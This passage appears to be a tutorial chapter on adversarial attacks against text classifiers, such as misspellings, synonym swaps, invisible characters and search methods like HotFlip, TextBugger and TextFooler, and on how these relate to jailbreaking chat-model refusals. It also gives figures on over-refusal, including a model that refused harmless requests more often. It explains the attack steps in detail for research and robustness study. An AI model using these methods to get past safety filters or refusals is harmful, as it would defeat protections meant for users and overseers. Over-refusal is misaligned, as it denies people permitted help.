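# Character, word and paraphrase attacks on text classifiers, and what they tell us about refusals in chat models

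## What counts as an adversarial change to a text, and what is a refusal?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. E-mail providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, websites use them to find abusive comments, and researchers often train them on film reviews, where the labels are "positive" and "negative". From about 2017, researchers showed that they could make good classifiers change their labels by misspelling a word, swapping it for a synonym or rephrasing a sentence, even though people still understood the text the same way. A perturbation is a change meant to preserve the text's meaning. If the model mislabels the perturbed text but people would still give it the original label, the text is an adversarial example.

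Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude make a decision that looks similar to a classifier's. Their developers train them to decline harmful requests, so they roughly either help or refuse. If a typo can make a classifier label a positive review as negative, perhaps a typo can also make a chat model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. How far the older research on classifiers applies to chat models depends on how closely a refusal resembles a label.

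### The attacker's problem

Before a classifier processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are often pieces of words. A common word may be a single token, while a rare or misspelt one tends to be split into several. The model uses the tokens to compute a score for each label, usually a number between 0 and 1, and outputs the label with the highest score.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, tested BERT, then one of the strongest models for classifying text, with an attack they called TextFooler. They wrote the attacker's task as two conditions. With x for the original text and x′ for the altered one, the attacker must find an x′ such that

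F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε.

Let x be the review "A thin plot, but the acting is superb and the ending works." Suppose the classifier F gives it the label F(x) = "positive". Let x′ be the same review with "terrific" in place of "superb". The first condition holds if F(x′) is "negative". Sim is a function that compares two texts and returns a number between 0 and 1, higher the closer they are in meaning, and ε (epsilon) is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. Suppose Sim gives this pair 0.9 and ε is 0.8. Then the second condition also holds. Without the second condition the task would be trivial, since anyone can get a different label by writing a different review.

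The formula admits some changes that the idea behind it excludes. Jin and colleagues wanted three things besides a changed label: people should still classify the text as before, judge that it means the same, and find it natural and grammatical. Sim only stands in for those judgements, because an algorithm cannot ask people about every word it tries. To compare whole sentences, Jin and colleagues used a model that turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and they measured how closely two lists point in the same direction. This measure may well give a high value to the film review and a version in which the acting is "dreadful", because the two share eleven of their twelve words and the same subject. The classifier could then be right to answer "negative", and both conditions would still hold. A text x′ that satisfies the formula is therefore only a candidate, and human readers have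 to establish whether it is an adversarial example.

The formula also compares F(x′) with F(x), not with the correct label, so it makes sense only for texts that the classifier originally got right. This limit will matter for refusals too.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker can see

Researchers sort adversarial changes by the size of the unit changed. A character-level attack alters single characters. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) lists swapping, substituting, deleting, inserting and repeating them, which can turn "superb" into "supreb" or "superbb". A word-substitution attack replaces words with near-synonyms. A paraphrase attack rewrites a phrase or the whole sentence, for example as "The story is slight, yet the cast is excellent and it ends well." Adding a distracting sentence also counts as a sentence-level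 attack, though it leaves the original words unchanged. These categories are not sharply separated, and *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), a survey, classes some typos as word-level changes.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four cases. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change at each point of the input would move the score. The other three cases are black-box. A score-based attacker submits texts and gets back the label and its score. A label-only attacker ("decision-based" in the paper) gets only the label. A blind attacker has to make changes without any feedback.

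The film review shows how seeing the score helps an attacker. If an attacker tries "terrific" and sees the score for "positive" drop from 0.94 to 0.71, they know that the change helped, keep it, and move on to the next word. If they could see only labels, they would get "positive" both times and learn almost nothing. Zang and colleagues built an attack that learns from its own attempts, rewarding each substitution by how far it lowered the score of the correct label. They couldn't measure this with labels alone, so they trained the attack on a substitute classifier whose scores they could see, relying on the fact that a text that fools one model often fools another. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) also describes the label-only setting as harder, and counted only a few attacks that worked there.

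Feedback also separates searched changes from random ones. Tests with random typos measure how often an ordinary slip changes the answer, while a search tests whether any variant changes it. If each of the review's six content words has ten acceptable near-synonyms, there are 11⁶ − 1, or 1,771,560, altered versions. A classifier that got 99.99% of them right would look almost perfect under random testing, but there would still be about 177 failures for a search to find. Searching can take many queries. One score-based attack that Zang and colleagues cite needed more than 2,000 on average per adversarial example.

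### Reading a refusal as a label

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it computes for the possible next tokens. No part of this process outputs the label "refuse". The model learns to decline harmful requests through safety tuning, though this training traditionally resembled that of a classifier. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), describes how developers treated each request as either safe or unsafe and taught the model to comply fully with the safe ones and refuse the rest.

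The attacker's problem carries over to chat models if a judge labels the replies. The judge J, a person or another model, sees the original request and the chat model M's reply, and returns "comply" or "refuse". Together, M and J act as the classifier F. The attacker starts from a request x that M refuses and looks for an x′ that asks for the same thing but gets a reply that J labels "comply".

A chat model's reply to the same prompt varies from one try to the next. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines a language model as a function from an input to a probability distribution over outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that judging an attack then means comparing whole distributions of possible replies. In practice, a rate of compliance replaces the single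 label of refusal or compliance. If a model has a 1% chance of complying with a request on each independent try, a person who asks a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one compliant reply (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A chat model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a compliant answer, means little unless the study states how many tries it allowed.

The judge must also decide which replies count as refusals. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, an early study of ChatGPT, Reuter and Schulze (2023) tried to sort replies into compliance and refusal but found a continuum. They defined eight kinds of reply, set aside two (requests for more information and incoherent text), and grouped the other six under the original two labels. Of 1,706 replies, 1,060 complied and 346 rejected the prompt outright. The remaining 300 answered a more acceptable question, disputed an assumption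 in the prompt, lectured the user, or disowned an answer and then gave it anyway. Reuter and Schulze counted all 300 as refusals, for a refusal rate of 38%. Counting only the outright rejections would have given a rate of 20% for the same replies.

More recent work tends to classify a reply by what it provides, regardless of what it says it will do. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three grades: full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. A reply that apologises and then does the task counts as compliance, whereas Reuter and Schulze would have called it a refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses four grades because it separates replies that provide nothing from those that offer a safer substitute.

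Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests, without any attack, to 16 models and had a judge model grade the 3,200 results. The judge agreed with human graders on 95 of the 100 replies that people also graded. The models did not comply in 77% of cases, complied in part in 4% and complied in full in 17%, while a safety filter blocked the remaining 2%. The rate of full or partial compliance ranged from 8% to 38% across the models. In about a fifth of cases, then, there was no clear refusal for an attacker to overturn. A study that alters requests and counts every compliant answer as a success will include answers the model would have given anyway, unless it first tests the unaltered requests.

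Newer training has made the two labels fit less well. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 to choose among three responses: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives only general, non-operational guidance, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. A judge with two labels has to put the safe-completion under one of them. The reward for each reply in training was its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both between 0 and 1, so an unsafe reply earned nothing however helpful it was, while a refusal with useful alternatives could still earn a good deal. OpenAI (2025) included the same idea in its published rules for model behaviour, which tell the model to follow instructions except in categories that call for "refusal or safe completion". The change may also matter for robustness, since a decision about what the reply may contain ought to depend less on how the request is phrased. In a controlled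 comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that the new training made replies safer when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses, and that safety was about the same on openly malicious requests.

Some replies that look like refusals have nothing to do with safety. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides refusals into those where the model is unable to do what the user asks and those where it ought not to. This distinction matters in practice for altered requests. If a model can't make sense of a badly garbled request and asks what the user meant, it has not recognised any harm, but a careless judge might record a refusal.

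Refusing a harmless request, called over-refusal, is also an error, the same flip in the other direction. A model can improve on one error while getting worse on the other, so developers report both rates, and any claim that a model has become harder to fool needs both. *Claude 4 1 System Card*, a 2025 report on tests of Claude Opus 4.1, says the model gave a harmless response to 98.76% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, up from 97.27% for the model before it. For a 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that in coding tests on cybersecurity it refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more often.

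### Where the likeness gives out

Even with a careful judge, an attack on a refusal differs from an attack on a label in three ways.

A chat model gives no score for "refuse". An attacker using a chat service sees only the reply, which is another refusal whenever an attempt fails, so they are in much the same position as the label-only attacker in the older studies. Using a judge to grade replies on a scale helps little, because most refusals get the lowest grade. White-box access also helps less than it did with classifiers. An attacker with the weights can compute the probability of any particular reply, but a refusal can be worded in countless ways, and no single number covers them all. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is a problem of principle, because nobody can write "harmful" as a formula to maximise, so researchers use proxies such as the probability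 that the reply opens with an agreeable phrase. A model can open with such a phrase and still not provide what the attacker asked for.

The model must also understand the altered request. A spammer whose message slips past the filter has succeeded, and it makes no difference what the filter took the message to be about. A person who wants an answer from a chat model needs the same model that failed to refuse to work out what the request means and to answer it well. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built this into their measure of success:

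score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the judge rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply with no useful content, which many earlier evaluations had counted as a success. Souly and colleagues also found that, in the models of the time, the alterations that got past safety tuning tended to make the answers worse. This loss in quality has since shrunk. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average loss of 33.1% on test questions for the small Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much more capable Opus 4.6.

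Finally, the only person who needs to read an altered request to a chat model is the attacker who wrote it, and the attacker already knows what it says, so the change need not escape human notice. Spam, by contrast, has to remain legible to its recipient, and an abusive comment has to reach its target with the abuse intact, which is why the classical problem requires Sim(x′, x) to be at least ε. Rando and colleagues argue more generally that limiting the size of the change made sense for classifiers because the right answer depended on the input (a picture of a cat changed into a picture of a dog should be labelled "dog"), whereas a harmful reply is harmful whatever the request looked like. They conclude that attacks on refusals have no meaningful bound.

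That seems slightly too strong for altered requests. The model still has to understand what the user wants, so the limit on changes is now set by what the model can understand and no longer by what a human reader would accept. As models improve, they can understand more heavily altered requests, and the limit loosens. Accidental typos are a separate case. A person who misspells a word in a hurry isn't attacking anything and usually leaves a text that anyone can read, so the older idea of a small change still applies, as it did to film reviews.

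## How do small character changes mislead a classifier?

Someone who reads that the acting in a film is "suprb" can tell from the letters that the word is "superb." Most text classifiers have no reliable way to do this. They use a table to convert each token into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and base all later computation on those vectors. Tokens with nearly the same spelling don't necessarily have similar vectors.

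In the simplest design, every token is a whole word, and all words missing from the model's dictionary share one entry, "unknown". If "superb" becomes "supreb" in the film review from the previous section, the classifier receives "A thin plot, but the acting is *unknown* and the ending works", which lacks the best evidence for "positive". Almost any misspelling has this effect, because a dictionary covers so few of the possible strings. There are about eight billion strings of seven letters, as Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues point out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), and a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words.

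BERT uses pieces of words, so it rarely needs an "unknown" entry. Its tokenizer might keep "superb" whole but cut "supreb" into "sup", "re" and "b" (an invented split, since real ones vary by tokenizer). The model then has three vectors that it learned mostly from other words, and it must use the context to work out what they mean together. Models that read single letters have a similar problem. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) checked which ordinary words such a model placed closest to a misspelt one. The closest words to "loral", a misspelling of "local", included "moral" and "coral", and the closest to "taln", from "talk", included "tall" and "talent". The original word was not among the nearest few in either case.

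### Finding the letter with the gradient

HotFlip is a white-box attack on classifiers that read characters. It relies on the loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues represent each position in the text as a row of slots, one for every symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 in the slot of the character that is there and a 0 in all the others. Replacing character a by character b at position i therefore lowers one slot from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If g(i, b) is the gradient at the slot of b in position i, the rate at which the loss rises with the number in that slot, then the estimated change in the loss is

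ΔJ ≈ g(i, b) − g(i, a).

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier gives the film review a probability of 0.94 for "positive", so the loss is −ln 0.94, or about 0.06. The gradient at the fourth letter of "superb" is −0.8 for the existing e, 0.9 for a and 0.3 for o. The gradient at the last letter is −0.5 for the existing b and 0.4 for d. Replacing e with a should then raise the loss by 0.9 − (−0.8) = 1.7, replacing e with o by 1.1, and replacing b with d by 0.9. The program picks "suparb" and estimates the new loss at 1.76, equivalent to a probability of 0.17 for "positive". But a gradient is accurate only for very small changes, and swapping a whole letter isn't one, so the program has to run the classifier on the new text to get the true loss. If that turns out to be 1.2, "positive" has a probability of 0.30, and a classifier with two labels will answer "negative".

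A text of 200 characters in an alphabet of 70 symbols allows 13,800 single replacements. Without the gradient, an attacker would have to submit every one of them to find the best. HotFlip ranks them all by their estimated effect after running the model once forwards and once backwards. To make several changes, it computes a new gradient after each one. It keeps the ten most promising altered texts at every step in case the best first change doesn't lead to a successful attack. It can also insert and delete letters, which it treats as a series of replacements because all the later letters in the word move by one place.

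Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, a collection of news items labelled as world, sports, business, or science and technology. Attacks that only replaced characters succeeded 98.16% of the time. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label for an item about a township's hundredth birthday from "world" to "science and technology". But the classifier had given "world" a probability of only 57% before the change, and most items needed more than one changed letter. In a separate test that also allowed insertions and deletions, the program changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a text of 200. It rejected any change that produced another word in the vocabulary. People labelled the altered items almost as accurately as the originals, with a median of 85.71% correct against 87.49%. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted the method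 to replace whole words under strict limits meant to preserve meaning, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the texts they started from.

### Finding the word with the score

An attacker who can't see a classifier's weights can still find out which words matter by comparing its scores with and without each word. DeepWordBug, an attack by Gao and colleagues, has four ways of doing this. The simplest replaces one word at a time with "unknown" and records how far the score for the current label falls. If "positive" has a score of 0.94 for the whole review and 0.61 with "superb" replaced (invented numbers again), the word's importance is 0.33. The second method scores the text up to and including a word, then the text up to the word before it, and takes the difference. The third does the same for the text from the word to the end, with and without the word, and the fourth combines the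 second and third. DeepWordBug then misspells the highest-ranked words by swapping two letters, or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. "Artist" can become "Artsit", "Arxist", "Artst" or "Articst".

Gao and colleagues' choice of edit hardly mattered for a word-based classifier, since nearly all of these edits led to the same "unknown". The ranking of words mattered much more. Across eight collections of texts, the best ranking cut the classifier's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value, while misspelling words at random cut it by 7%.

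Gao and colleagues, however, allowed up to 30 edits per text, which was 16% of the words in an average e-mail from their spam collection but about three-quarters of the words in an average AG's News item. Most people would not call misspelling three-quarters of a text's words a small change. Oddly, random misspellings under the same limit lowered accuracy on AG's News only from 90.5% to 89.3%.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) needed far fewer changes. In the black-box version, the program submits each sentence to the classifier separately and starts with the one that scores highest for the current label. It ranks the words in that sentence by how much the score drops when each is deleted, then tries five edits on the top-ranked word. For "foolish" these are "f oolish" (a space), "folish" (a missing letter), "fooilsh" (a swap), "fo0lish" (a look-alike character) and "silly" (a different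 word). It keeps whichever edit lowers the score most and moves on to the next word, stopping when the label flips or a computed similarity to the original falls below 0.8. Because one of the five edits replaces the whole word, the results don't show the effect of character changes alone.

Li and colleagues tried this on commercial services that rated the sentiment of film reviews. Every attack on Amazon's service succeeded, changing an average of 1.2% of the words, or two or three in a typical 216-word review. On Google's service, 70.1% of attacks succeeded. When the researchers changed a tenth of the words at random in tests on their own classifiers, fewer than 3% of attempts succeeded. The services tested were the 2018 versions, and the companies told the researchers they would fix the problem in the next version.

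### How little is enough

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) let an attacker make one or two character edits to a single sentence from a film review. The edits could not change a word's first or last letter, or any word shorter than four letters. Their program tried every permitted edit until one flipped the label. If no single edit worked and a second was allowed, the program kept the most damaging first edit and searched again.

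The table gives after-attack accuracy, the share of texts that a classifier still labels correctly after the attack. HotFlip and TextBugger report success rates instead. The entries marked "est." are accuracies calculated from those rates, assuming the attacks started only from texts the classifier had labelled correctly.

| Attack | Texts | Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
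| HotFlip, replacements only | AG's News | character-based | 91.7% | 1.7% (est.) |
| DeepWordBug, up to 30 edits | AG's News | word-based | 90.5% | 21.3% |
| DeepWordBug, up to 30 edits | AG's News | character-based | 90.0% | 30.8% |
| DeepWordBug, up to 30 edits | Enron e-mails (spam or not) | word-based | 96.4% | 25.8% |
| DeepWordBug, up to 30 edits | Enron e-mails (spam or not) | character-based | 95.6% | 76.4% |
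| TextBugger | IMDB film reviews | Google's service | 85.3% | 25.5% (est.) |
| TextBugger | IMDB film reviews | Microsoft's service | 89.6% | 0% (est.) |
| Pruthi and colleagues, one edit | film review sentences | word-based | 79.2% | 58.6% |
| Pruthi and colleagues, one edit | film review sentences | BERT | 90.3% | 45.8% |
| Pruthi and colleagues, two edits | film review sentences | BERT | 90.3% | 24.6% |

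The rows can't be used to rank the attacks, because the texts, the classifiers and the permitted changes all differ. But they do show that a search can cause many errors with very small changes. After a single edit to each sentence, BERT was right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two labels, because the program searched for an edit that made BERT fail on that sentence. The sentences stayed readable, and people judged that 48 of 50 altered reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

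Pruthi and colleagues found that typos did more damage to models that read pieces of words or single letters than to a model that reads whole words, even though a typo leaves most of the word intact. After one edit, their word-based classifier kept 74% of its original accuracy, while BERT, which reads pieces of words, kept 51% and a purely character-based model kept 46%. They explain this by the number of different inputs an attacker can create for each model. Under their rules, "beautiful" allows six swaps, seven deletions and about 200 different insertions. A word-based model treats nearly all of these as the same "unknown" word, so if the first one fails, the others will too. BERT receives a different input for each one, so the attacker has many more chances to find one that works. The results for different edits fit this account. BERT's accuracy fell to 64.1% when the attacker could only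 swap letters and to 46.2% when the attacker could only insert them.

Gao and colleagues had found the opposite order, with larger losses for the word-based model (68% on average) than for the character-based one (48%). The two results are probably compatible. Each DeepWordBug edit removed a whole word from the word-based model's input but only one character from the other's. A character-based model also gives an attacker many possible edits, but these help only if the attacker tries them, and DeepWordBug did not try alternatives for each edit.

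### Errors that nobody searched for

*CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of misspellings that people use online, argues that the edits in TextBugger and DeepWordBug come from guesses about models' weaknesses rather than from observing how people write. These edits still fool classifiers, but the attacks' success rates are limited evidence of how classifiers handle ordinary typing.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, had already used real mistakes, though on translation systems and without any search. They collected errors from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' essays, and inserted one wherever a word in their French, German or Czech test texts had a recorded misspelling, which changed between 40% and 51% of the words. They scored the English translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human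 translation on a scale from 0 to 100. For German, the score fell from 34.2 to 10.7 for a system that used pieces of words, from 34.8 to 14.0 for one that built its words from characters, and from 38.7 to 18.6 for Google Translate. Replacing one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard lowered the word-piece system's score further, to 0.6, but these typos were put in every word.

Belinkov and Bisk also gave a scrambled German sentence to a native speaker, who translated it without trouble. One of the translation systems produced a sentence that repeated the phrase "most important features" and misspelt "Cambridge University".

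Random errors barely affected the classifiers in the studies by Gao and colleagues and Li and colleagues, yet errors that no search had selected ruined these translations. The amount of noise explains some of the difference, but the task probably explains more, because a translation depends on nearly every word, while a review's label may depend on two or three that a random typo is likely to miss. Later work also found that it is harder to prepare a model for real mistakes than for artificial ones. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), training on artificial typos recovered half of the BLEU lost to natural errors in German but only a fifth in Czech, and made no significant difference on a second test set.

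### Changes that nobody can see

A computer stores text as a sequence of numeric codes, and different codes can look the same on a screen, as the Latin and Cyrillic "a" do. Some codes display nothing, and others reverse the direction of the text or delete a neighbouring character. The text a person sees can therefore be quite different from the text a classifier processes. Spammers knew this before most researchers did. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), a security team found in late 2018 that phishing e-mails were getting past Microsoft's Office 365 with invisible characters inside their malicious links.

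*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) replaced letters with visually similar ones and found that leading models performed substantially worse on several tasks, while people were affected mildly or not at all. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) combined look-alikes with invisible characters and characters that change text direction or delete text. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that the attack works on the tokenizer. The characters are missing from the model's vocabulary, so the word around them becomes "unknown" or breaks into the wrong pieces. A black-box search chooses where to put them, using the score of the correct label. Boucher and colleagues report that three such insertions could make most models useless, including commercial systems from Microsoft and Google.

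These are perhaps the clearest adversarial examples in text, because a reader who cannot tell x′ from x would hardly give them different labels. They are also among the easiest to remove, since a program can delete invisible codes and convert look-alikes before the model gets the text, as Boucher and colleagues recommended. Some current systems still seem vulnerable to them. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) proposes using look-alike characters to stop students from handing their homework to a chat model, and claims that a simple version can "effectively fool all modern LLMs". The evidence comes from theory problems in one introductory course and concerns wrong answers, not refusals.

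### Are character attacks easy to stop?

By the early 2020s many researchers thought character attacks were easy to defend against, mainly because a spelling corrector placed in front of the classifier had worked well in tests. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, dispute this with Charmer, a black-box search that uses the classifier's scores. An edit can go at any character or in any gap around the characters, so a text of n characters has 2n + 1 possible places, and "superb" has thirteen. Charmer puts a test character in each place and measures how much closer this brings the classifier to a mistake. It then tries deletion and every character of the alphabet in the twenty most sensitive places, keeps the most damaging result and repeats the process from there. This search can find a sensitive place inside a seemingly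 unimportant word, which a word-by-word ranking like TextBugger's can overlook.

Charmer's attacks on BERT succeeded 97% to 100% of the time across five text datasets. On film review sentences, every attack succeeded, with an average of 1.47 character edits, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 92.4% to zero. TextFooler, the synonym attack from the previous section, succeeded 95.2% of the time on the same model but changed about 17 characters per sentence.

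Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that the correctors worked well only because earlier attackers followed rules like those of Pruthi and colleagues, which barred changes to short words and to the first and last letters of words. Against one defence, which gives similarly spelt words a shared code, Charmer succeeded 0.96% of the time when it followed all the rules, including one that limited it to lowercase English letters, and 98.09% of the time without the lowercase rule.

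The old rules helped preserve meaning, however. If an attacker may edit short words, changing one letter can turn "not" into "now", and the classifier may then be right to change its answer. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) favors character attacks over word substitutions because they tend to preserve meaning better, but it also cites a case in which changing one character produced a different word and an image generator drew a different object. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allow an edit to destroy a word as long as the sentence keeps its overall meaning, which they check with a computed similarity. Some of Charmer's successes may therefore not be adversarial examples.

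A faster version of Charmer was also tested on Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small chat model from 2023. Each text was placed between instructions that asked for a label, and each possible label was scored by its probability as the next token. The attack succeeded in 95.5% of attempts on film review sentences, and in 93.5% and 97.1% on two tasks with pairs of texts, averaging 1.7 to 2.6 edits. The 93.5% contradicts the paper's claim of more than 95% on every benchmark. Safety tuning and a much larger model did not make these labels hard to flip. But the search relied on the probability of the correct label, and refusals come without a score.

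## How do synonym swaps and paraphrases mislead a classifier?

A spelling corrector would leave "A thin plot, but the acting is splendid and the ending functions" unchanged, because every word is in the dictionary. The sentence still praises the film, if a little stiffly, but a classifier that labels the original review "positive" may label this one "negative". The classifier learned from its training texts how strongly each word is associated with each label, and "superb" may have appeared in thousands of positive reviews but "splendid" in only a few dozen. The vectors for the two words are probably close but not identical, and an attacker can search for swaps that exploit the difference.

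An attacker can make typos using only the letters of the alphabet, but swapping synonyms requires a list of acceptable replacements for each word and a way to decide which words to replace. The best-known attacks of 2018 to 2020 differ mainly in how they solve these two problems.

### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, uses only the classifier's labels and scores. Like TextBugger, it ranks words by how far the score falls when each is deleted. For a text X with the correct label Y, the importance of a word w is

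I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w),

where F_Y is the classifier's score for Y. Sometimes the deletion alone changes the label, say to Z. The program then adds the rise in the score for Z. If there are only two labels and their scores add up to 1, this exactly doubles the importance. A deletion that lowers "positive" from 0.94 to 0.40, for instance, gives 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08.

A classifier might give the review "A thin plot, but the acting is superb and the ending works" a score of 0.94 for "positive" (all scores here are invented). Without "superb" the score is 0.61, so the word's importance is 0.33. Without "works" it is 0.78, for an importance of 0.16. "Acting" has an importance of only 0.04, and deleting "thin" raises the score to 0.97, for an importance of −0.03. The program skips function words such as "the" and "but", because replacing them tends to break the grammar, and starts with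 "superb".

TextFooler looks up the 50 words whose vectors are closest to that of "superb" and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at a right angle. Ordinary word vectors would work poorly here because "good" and "bad" occur in much the same sentences and so get similar vectors. TextFooler therefore uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted to find synonyms.

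Suppose this produces "terrific", "magnificent", "splendid", "lavish" and "superbly". A part-of-speech check removes "superbly" because it is an adverb. The program then puts each remaining word into the review and checks whether the whole sentence is similar enough to the original, using the condition Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε from the first section. If ε is 0.8 and the version with "lavish" gets 0.74, the program discards that word too. The classifier gives the other three versions scores of 0.71, 0.66 and 0.58 for "positive". None of them flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "splendid", which lowers the score most, and moves on to "works".

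This time the candidates are "succeeds" (0.52), "functions" (0.44) and "operates" (0.37), and the last two flip the label. Of those two, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to its original meaning, regardless of score. If that is "functions", the result is the sentence at the start of this section.

The search is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders a replacement. It could miss a pair of replacements that work only together, but it needs few queries. The example takes 19 queries: one for the original, twelve for the deletions and six for the candidates. Trying every combination of synonyms, as in the first section, could take well over a million.

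### What it did to BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked about 1,000 texts from each of several collections. The last two rows of the table cover textual entailment, in which the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. TextFooler changed only the second sentence, so the lengths in those rows are for that sentence alone.

| Texts | Average length | BERT's accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
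|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Film review sentences (MR) | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG's News | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| News articles, real or fake | 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Entailment, SNLI | 8 words | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| Entailment, MultiNLI | 11 words | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

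The amount of rewriting behind these percentages varies widely. In an IMDB review, 6.1% is about thirteen words out of more than two hundred. In an AG's News item, 22% is nine or ten words out of 43, and a reader would probably notice something odd. The next section discusses whether the altered texts kept their meaning.

BERT withstood the attacks slightly better than earlier classifiers did. One of those, a convolutional network, which looks for informative groups of neighbouring words, fell from 89.2% to 0.0% accuracy on the IMDB reviews when 3.5% of the words were changed. All the classifiers held up somewhat better on the news articles than on the other texts. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a real article look fake to the classifier, but much harder to make a fake one look real.

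Most of the attack's effect came from ranking the words to decide which to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same number of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on film review sentences was 68.3% after the attack, compared with 11.5% when the words were ranked. On AG's News it was 80.8% compared with 12.5%. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that misspelling randomly chosen words did little harm.

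Entailment seems especially fragile because the answer can depend on one word. In one published example, BERT changed its answer when "The child is at the beach" became "The youngster is at the shore". The same dependence makes it easy for a swap to change the correct answer by accident. If the first sentence mentions a running kid, replacing "a kid is running" with "a girl is running" in the second means it no longer follows from the first, as Jin and colleagues note in their own list of errors.

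Most of the altered reviews fooled only the classifier that TextFooler had searched against. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the IMDB reviews that fooled the convolutional network, close to its accuracy on ordinary reviews. The two older classifiers correctly labelled 84.1% and 85.1% of the reviews that fooled BERT. Altered entailment examples fooled other classifiers more often, with between 49.4% and 67.7% labelled correctly. An attacker who can't see a classifier's scores has to practise on a substitute model. These figures suggest that this would have worked poorly against a review classifier but moderately well against an entailment classifier.

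### Other searches, other synonyms

Before TextFooler, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) made the same kind of attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the best to make new ones. Each text in the first generation has one word replaced. The program scores every text by how strongly the classifier favours the wrong label, then draws pairs of parents, with higher scorers more likely to be drawn. A child takes each word from one parent or the other at random, and then the program replaces one more word. If one parent contains "splendid" and the other "functions", their child may inherit both. Unlike a greedy search, this method can also undo a replacement that didn't help, because a child may not inherit it.

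The genetic attack chooses a replacement from a word's eight nearest neighbours. It uses a language model to discard the four that fit the context worst, then keeps the one that most raises the classifier's score for the wrong label. Against an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, the attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version that chose from the same replacements succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words. Alzantot and colleagues took this as evidence that genetic search works better than greedy search.

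Jin and colleagues' results make that doubtful. TextFooler is also greedy, yet it succeeded on 99.7% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM while changing 5.1% of the words. The greedy program that did so badly in 2018 picked words at random, favouring those with many neighbours, without measuring which ones affected the classifier's output. Ranking the words well therefore seems to matter more than using a clever search. The two studies also reported very different success rates on entailment (70.0% for the genetic attack and 95.8% for TextFooler), but the genetic attack had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, while any wrong label counted as a success for TextFooler.

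An attack called PWWS changed the ranking itself. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, saw that a word can matter a great deal and still have no synonym that does any damage. They first find the most damaging synonym for every word, then rank the words by

H(w) = softmax(S)(w) × ΔP(w).

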